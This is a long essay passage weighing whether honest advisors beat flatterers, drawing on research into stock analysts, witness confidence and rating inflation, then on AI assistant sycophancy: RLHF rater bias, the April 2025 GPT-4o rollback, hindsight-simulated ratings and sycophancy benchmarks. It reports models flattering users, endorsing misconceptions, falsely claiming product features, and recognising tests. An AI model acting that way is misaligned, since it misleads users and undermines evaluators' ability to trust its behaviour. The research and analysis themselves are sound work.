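Stock analysts are a better test of what happens when outcomes arrive quickly. A brokerage analyst forecasts a company's profits, and the company soon reports the real figure. Anyone can compare the two, so observability (q) is close to 1.

*Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) compared analysts' forecasts with their later job moves. A visible track record helped those who had earned it, since relatively accurate forecasters were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage. But among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than their colleagues did better.

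Optimism mattered more to analysts' careers in two situations. The first was when the analyst's employer had underwritten the company's shares, meaning it had helped the company sell them to investors. The brokerage then had a reason to keep that company happy and its shares popular. The second was the stock market mania of the late 1990s, when accuracy also mattered less to careers. Brokerages therefore seem to have known which analysts were accurate but sometimes valued optimism more. More feedback would not have solved that problem, because brokerages decide whom to promote, and their interests differ from those of the investors who follow the advice.

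*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts that departed from the consensus, even at the same level of accuracy. Theories of reputational cheap talk predict this pressure to conform for advisors who have yet to prove their ability.

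Flattery can improve an advisor's track record. Ke and Yu (2006) studied analysts who bias their forecasts to please a company's managers, and concluded that they do so to get better access to what the managers know. Analysts who began the year with an optimistic forecast and ended it with a slightly pessimistic one, so that the company could beat expectations, made more accurate forecasts and were less likely to be fired. The results held whether or not the brokerage did investment banking, so separating research from banking wouldn't remove the motive.

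*Career concerns of banking analysts* found a similar pattern among analysts who cover banks. Their first forecast of the year was more optimistic, and their last more pessimistic, for banks that might later hire them. The same analysts showed no such pattern for banks unlikely to hire them, so the bias is hard to attribute to temperament. Analysts with a stronger bias were more likely to move to a more reputable bank.

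The bias became stronger after the Global Settlement, a 2003 agreement between US regulators and large investment banks that was meant to protect analysts' independence. One possible reason is that analysts could no longer gain as much by pleasing their current employer's clients, so they had more reason to please a future employer.

Competition among stock analysts seems to have helped. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2010 study by Hong and Kacperczyk that found benefits from it, and they point to two differences from credit ratings. Institutional investors, who use analysts' advice, indirectly pay for it, and they learn much sooner how forecasts turned out. Both are conditions under which losing a user's trust should hurt an advisor most. Still, a visible record and paying users reduced analysts' bias but did not eliminate it.

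### Do buyers of advice reward confidence or accuracy?

Advisors can also attract clients by sounding sure of themselves. Confidence, like agreement, can make an answer more appealing before anyone knows whether it is right.

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, set up a market in which people earned money by guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph. In each of eight rounds, a guesser could buy advice from one of four other participants. Guessers could see how confident each advisor was before choosing, but not the advisor's estimate. More confident advisors attracted more buyers, and advisors responded by claiming increasing precision over the rounds.

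Guessers tended to avoid advisors who had recently been wrong, but they were more strongly drawn to confident ones. The escalation in confidence disappeared when each guesser could only decide whether to buy from a single advisor, so the reward for overstating what they knew came from competition between advisors.

Other experiments suggest that exposed errors hurt confident people most. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses in a fictional trial. Before any mistake came to light, a confident witness seemed more credible than a hesitant one. A witness who was shown to be wrong about a detail lost more credibility if she had been sure of it, and the hesitant witness could end up more credible.

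In *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know (and What You Don't)* (2008), Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun had people choose between two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the witness who was sure when she was right and unsure when she was wrong, rather than judging by confidence or accuracy alone. An honest advisor who admits doubt can therefore gain credibility from a mistake that would discredit an advisor who feigned certainty.

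These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tenney and colleagues showed people both the error and the witness's confidence about it, whereas Radzevick and Moore's guessers had to remember results from earlier rounds while choosing among four sellers. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, varied feedback directly. Confident but inaccurate advisors lost credibility when people saw the advisors' past accuracy. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisors had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying a confident-sounding advisor's record.

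That last result is a particular problem for the argument that honesty wins, because it means q isn't fixed. The manner that makes an advisor persuasive also makes users less likely to check its answers. Suppose the flatterer in the running example always sounds certain. It is wrong on 30% of questions, so if the user checks one answer in ten, she has an even chance of catching at least one error within 23 questions. If its confidence makes her check only one in thirty, she needs about 69 questions for the same chance.

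### When the people served give the marks

A public score should help users who can't judge an advisor from their own experience. But it can only reflect what raters knew at the time and were willing to say.

Carrell and West (2010) studied the first limitation in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, using records from the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to teachers in its compulsory courses, so popular teachers can't attract better students. Everyone in a course follows the same syllabus and takes the same exam, and students must then take more advanced courses that build on it. Carrell and West could therefore compare how students rated each teacher's course with how they did in its exam and in the courses that followed.

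Teachers whose students did well in the first exam tended to receive better evaluations, but their students did worse in later courses. Less experienced teachers tended to produce better early results, and more experienced teachers tended to produce better later results. One explanation is that some teachers concentrated on what the exam would cover, while others made the course harder and taught students to understand the subject.

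The evaluations reflected real success in the exam, but students filled them in before later courses showed how much they had learned. A university that promoted teachers on these scores would have favored early results at the expense of later ones, even though every student had answered sincerely.

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors*, found the same pattern outside a military academy. Using random assignment at Bocconi University in Milan, they found that teachers who improved students' later results tended to get worse evaluations. People who rate advice on the spot, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up button, are in a similar position to those students.

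Filippas, Horton and Golden studied the second limitation in *Reputation Inflation* (2022), using an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers and rate them after each job. Public scores rose over the years until most were close to the maximum. Better work could explain some of the rise, but clients' private feedback didn't show the same improvement. When the platform began publishing combined private scores, those started to rise too.

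Filippas and colleagues think that clients don't want to harm the person they have hired. Once most scores are high, a middling score looks like a complaint, so a considerate client gives a high one, which pushes the average up further. Clients often know what they received, so q may be high, but other clients don't learn from the score what those clients received.

Ratings can become much less informative when clients keep quiet about bad work. Suppose one freelancer does good work on 95% of jobs and another on 80%. If every client reports honestly, a new client needs about 32 ratings to tell, with odds of 20 to 1, which kind of freelancer she is looking at. If clients keep quiet about nine bad jobs in ten, the two scores become 99.5% and 98%, and she needs about 370 ratings.

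Rating inflation also changes freelancers' incentives. A freelancer who knows that clients give low marks only when they are annoyed has more reason to avoid annoying them than to fix a fault they might overlook. Telling a client that a project is a bad idea is riskier for a freelancer with a score of 4.9 than for one with 3.7, because one poor rating stands out more.

### How AI assistants differ

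The first difference is the number of clients. Bolton and colleagues cite figures from US regulators showing that 12 firms arranged 80% of a sample of subprime mortgage deals, so a rating agency that offended one of them could lose a large part of its business. They also cite evidence that agencies rated large issuers' products more favourably. A company with millions of chatbot users loses little by disappointing any one of them. It therefore has less reason to give in to a particular user, but just as much reason to adopt a habit that most users like.

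Chatbot users can also leave more easily than rating agencies' customers could, since most can try a rival in a minute. Regulators wrote the major agencies' ratings into their rules, so many investors had to keep using them even after losing faith in them, and a borrower who disliked Moody's still needed a rating that investors would accept. The rating agencies' record may therefore understate how quickly AI advisors, honest or not, can lose users.

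The most important difference between these advisors and chatbots is that chatbots personalise their answers. A credit rating or a profit forecast is public and the same for everyone. When it turns out to be wrong, every investor can see the error, and researchers can collect thousands of cases and compare advisors, as Hong and Kubik did. A chatbot gives its opinion of a business plan to one person, and if the business closes, that person may be the only one to find out, so the next user with a similar plan never hears about it.

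## How AI assistants are selected in training and in the market

An AI assistant goes through two rounds of selection before the public can judge it. During training, ways of answering that earn higher scores become more common. The developer then decides which trained version to release. After release, users keep it, complain about it or leave. A flattering assistant can do well at one of these stages and badly at another.

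### What raters reward when they read an answer

A common way of training assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices.
3. The assistant writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

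The people in the first step usually choose between answers when they read them, before anyone could know how the advice turned out. In the running example, the honest advisor and the flatterer give different answers to 360 questions, and the honest answer is right on 255 of them. Suppose a rater picks the correct answer when they can work it out, and otherwise picks the answer that agrees with the user. The honest answer then wins more than half of the comparisons only if the rater can work out at least 71% of those 255 questions (180/255). Below that, agreement earns the higher average score. If the assistant can't tell which questions the rater will work out, enough training on these scores will teach it to agree every time.

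Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards answers that agree with the user in 15,000 comparisons from a collection that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people picked, though no single feature changed the probability of an answer being picked by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

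In another test, the user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model for Claude 2 ranked a polished answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually ranked above the polished answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it ranked below it 45% of the time.

Human raters likewise tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so resentment at being corrected can't explain their errors. They had no internet access, and on hard questions they often couldn't tell a sound argument from one that was merely convincing. Explaining corrections and letting raters look things up should therefore both make raters more likely to choose honest answers.

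Training on such ratings doesn't always increase flattery. When the Claude 2 preference model chose among answers from a model instructed to flatter, its choices were less sycophantic than the typical answer. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices were sycophantic even when it had 4,096 answers to choose from, compared with about 25% for a model that always ranked truthful answers highest. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before this stage of its training, so human ratings weren't the only source.

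Newer evidence suggests that raters are less biased towards agreement than this history implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. They scored how far each answer agreed with the user, and separately judged whether agreement was appropriate.

| Collection | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
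|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, and it varied between datasets when the user was wrong. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, people in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer 23 points more often than the less agreeable one, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. A developer can therefore reduce the reward for flattery by changing who rates the answers and what it asks them to judge.

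A model can learn to flatter even from accurate ratings. In the running example, a rater who knew every correct answer would still reward agreement on 70% of questions, because the user is right that often. A preference model that learned only that agreement is usually good would fit those ratings fairly well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this possibility, but they did not train a model on the choices they studied.

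Developers also use AI models to rate answers against written criteria, which can reward flattery by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to have this effect, including supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write criteria for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, yet the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

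A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, was then trained on each set of criteria and, separately, on criteria for the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the 20 qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 points after ten steps. With 20 qualities picked at random, the effects went in both directions, so the danger comes from particular wordings, not from AI raters in general.

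### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can test an update on some users before releasing it. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, and the test results favoured it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

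OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

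The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong with the HH version, because it did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it released HH because the results of its other tests looked good.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. The restoration took about a day.

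#### What the reversal shows

The daily return figures are some of the best evidence that flattery can win users, because they record what people did, whereas most of the experiments described earlier asked people what they intended to do. But nobody has published how much more often HH's users came back. The update also changed other things, such as how the model used memory, so flattery may explain only part of the difference.

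Public exposure then reversed the choice within days, before anyone had time to follow the advice and fail. Users recognised the flattery by its pattern, as the earlier calculations suggest they can when an advisor agrees with everything. Being able to compare their conversations also helped. In an A/B test, each user sees only her own conversations and may believe the assistant when it calls her brilliant. She is more likely to doubt the compliment when thousands of strangers report receiving it too.

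The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic, though less so. It dated from late March, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Users often face the same trade-off, because the most capable assistant available may not be the most honest one.

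The most serious harm also took the longest to discover. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. Users quickly share a chatbot's ridiculous praise for a café, but those it has convinced of a delusion are the least likely to report it. The conversations were also private, and OpenAI wasn't yet searching them for signs of distress.

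The reversal was a case of discipline, because OpenAI changed course before we could see whether many users would leave. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over the model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The experts consulted for *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) saw no easy fix.

### The protest against a colder model

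In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. After protests, OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o. It later released a warmer model, GPT-5.1, and eventually retired GPT-4o.

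These protests seem to be the opposite of those in April, but both may have come from small groups. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, who could post many complaints while barely affecting the average across all users. The number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of what most users want.

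Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company thus had commercial reasons to make its product more appealing just after releasing a less flattering version. But its rivals may have been attracting users with better technology, and the report gives no evidence that they flattered users more.

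Users may also have missed GPT-4o's warmth more than its tendency to agree with them. The two models differed in both, so we can't tell from the protests which mattered. By late November, ChatGPT users could choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". If these change only the tone, users who want a kinder assistant can have one without losing honest advice. But given the earlier finding that training for warmth increases sycophancy, someone should check whether the assistant reaches the same conclusions with the friendly personality as with the candid one.

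GPT-4o's retirement doesn't show that honesty won in the end. OpenAI made that decision, and it had already made a newer model the default.

### Who carries the reputation

Millions of people use the same model, so in principle they could share a single record of how its advice turned out. One user could take more than nine years to collect the 49 outcomes needed to tell the honest advisor from the flatterer. If 490 people each asked one question, and one in ten learned the outcome, they could pool that many outcomes in a week.

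But people don't post a random sample of their experiences. If they are five times as likely to post about a wrong answer as about a right one, 47% of posts about the honest assistant would report a mistake, compared with 68% of posts about the flatterer. Both would look worse than they are, but the honest one would still look better. If the flatterer's reassurance makes its users half as likely to post about its mistakes, its figure would fall to 52%, and most of the difference would disappear.

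An assistant's answers also vary with the user. The more it knows about each user, the less people can infer from a lie to one user about what it would tell another.

 

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using someone else's profile instead made little difference.

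The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34%) than with users who seemed open to it (14%). The people who receive the most flattery may therefore be the least inclined to complain. The user profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o under the same name in the year before the rollback. It didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. A user who noticed her assistant becoming more agreeable had no easy way to find out what had changed.

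The record therefore attaches mostly to the brand. In Klein and Leffler's terms, a valuable brand gives the developer a lot to lose. But a shared record also makes a flattering version harder to detect. Suppose a company releases five versions, four honest and one a flatterer, and each answers the same number of questions. The brand's overall accuracy is 82%, compared with 85% if all five had been honest. Someone who sees only the brand's record would need about 940 known outcomes to detect the difference with odds of 20 to 1, compared with about 49 if the flattering version had a separate record.

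### Ratings given after the outcome

A developer could collect ratings later, once users know how the advice turned out. This is slow, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to get better training data. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the outcome instead.

When a user rates advice as soon as she receives it, her rating depends on how well she expects things to go, so the assistant can raise its score by making her too optimistic. In Liang and colleagues' method, a separate simulation predicts what happens after she acts, and the rater sees this prediction before giving a score. The prediction may be wrong, but the simulation has no access to what the assistant told her, so the assistant can't raise its score by distorting the prediction.

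One experiment compared small Llama models trained on immediate ratings with ones trained on hindsight ratings, using them to advise simulated shoppers. The assistant could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three available had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

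Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one assistant or the other. "True benefit" in the table is −1 if the buyer chose a product without the feature they needed and 0 if they bought nothing. If they chose a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
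| Satisfaction afterwards, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both assistants, so an A/B test of satisfaction would have shown almost no difference. Yet on average, people who used the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing. Honesty barely lowered the second assistant's approval here, probably because these shoppers had no cherished beliefs for it to contradict.

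Relying on a simulator also limits what we can conclude about flattery. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, but no simulation can reliably predict how a friend would have responded to an apology. If the simulator's predictions about restaurants are as optimistic as the user's, hindsight ratings will reward optimistic advice about them. On a separate test of sycophancy, hindsight training lowered the model's score only from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700.

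After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is a better measure than a thumbs-up, but it still doesn't show how the advice turned out. In the three-week study described earlier, users felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot, so a satisfaction rating at the end would still have favoured it.

### Scoring stated probabilities

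When a question gets a definite answer, a scoring rule can reward an advisor for saying exactly how confident it is. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability the advisor stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the honest advisor in the running example disagrees with the user and believes there is a 71% chance that she is wrong. If it says 71% and she is wrong, it scores (1 − 0.71)², or about 0.08. If she is right, it scores 0.71², or about 0.50. Its expected score is 0.71 × 0.08 + 0.29 × 0.50, or about 0.21. Other statements do worse on average:

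| Stated chance that the user is wrong | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% (flattery) | 0.58 |
| 50% (diplomacy) | 0.25 |
| 71% (what the advisor believes) | 0.21 |
| 95% (exaggeration) | 0.26 |

This holds for any belief. If the advisor believes the probability is p and reports r, its expected score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when the advisor reports what it believes. A rule with this property, called a proper scoring rule, avoids the problem in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model because the advisor's reward depends on a fixed formula rather than on the evaluator's judgment of its ability.

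A leaderboard that rewards only the best score can undo this. Suppose two assistants both believe there is a 71% chance that the user is wrong, and one of them reports 71%. If the other reports 72%, it will score better whenever the user is wrong, which gives it a 71% chance of winning instead of a tie. Developers who advertise that their model came first have a similar reason to prefer exaggeration.

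Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. An assistant that gets questions whose answers are 95% certain can average 0.05 by always saying 95%, which looks far better than the honest advisor's 0.21. Comparisons are fair only if every assistant answers the same questions. Scoring rules also don't apply to advice without a forecast, such as praise for a novel or silence about its ending.

### Published tests of sycophancy

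Published tests could give users information that would take them years to gather themselves. An assessor with a list of questions and known answers can collect 49 outcomes in minutes. But developers run many of these tests on their own models and choose which results to emphasise.

According to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, rates it as less sycophantic than earlier Anthropic models and other leading models. Another Anthropic report, on how people ask Claude for personal guidance, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. A model can be less sycophantic than its rivals and still often flatter people on the subjects where they are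 least able to check its answers.

Comparisons with other models also depend on which ones the developer picks. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi complained that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought sycophancy was the clearest case.

Independent tests avoid this conflict of interest but tend to arrive late. Researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 questions in which someone describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks for approval. In one, a person tells his parents about his siblings' bad habits with money and asks whether it isn't natural for them to trust his judgement more. Alibaba's model Qwen called this healthy and mature, while Claude pointed out warning signs.

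БНТ Новини, the news service of Bulgaria's public broadcaster, describes the results in *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* ("When artificial intelligence agrees with us even when we are wrong"). The chatbots challenged the user's behaviour in about nine cases out of ten, and some sided with the user mainly in morally grey cases, such as white lies to a partner. But the models were at least a year old, and their developers had since released successors. According to the article, even the newest Gemini falls short of the score that Google treats as a sign of good balance.

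Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 14 models. When the models had no user profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the bottom of that range. The researchers worked at Meta, which competes with Anthropic, so they had no commercial reason to favor Claude. Differences this large would matter to users choosing an assistant if they knew about them.

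### Outside assessment and its blind spots

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that a system could reasonably have recognised as likely to be false. An assessor wouldn't have to prove an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish even for people. They suggested that outside institutions evaluate systems before release and in use, but warned that political interests might capture those institutions and use them for censorship.

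Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports a narrower proposal from the researchers who ran the experiments on personal quarrels. They want "behavioral" audits that would test a model for sycophancy before its release.

A test based on falsehoods would catch the flatterer in the running example when it endorses an answer it has reason to think wrong. The main objection is that the test would miss flattery by omission, which Chandra and colleagues' simulations suggest can be harder for a suspicious user to spot. A developer that trained its model to pass the test might therefore make the problem worse.

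In an informal experiment for TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*, a journalist made false claims about the climate and then threatened to leave unless the chatbots agreed. ChatGPT mostly kept to the scientific consensus, but it also apologised for being "too defensive" and assured him that his claims had merit. It would therefore pass a test of factual accuracy but might fail one that also counted undue validation. The article also cites a report by UNESCO and University College London which found that many models quickly abandon climate facts when users object.

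A single question from a stranger, as in the Würzburg study, can't reveal flattery that appears only after a long conversation or when the model has a profile of the user. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Thezvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessor, though he considers the effect on its results unclear. Assessors could reduce both problems by adding realistic profiles and mixing their questions into ordinary use, so that the model can't tell which answers they will check.
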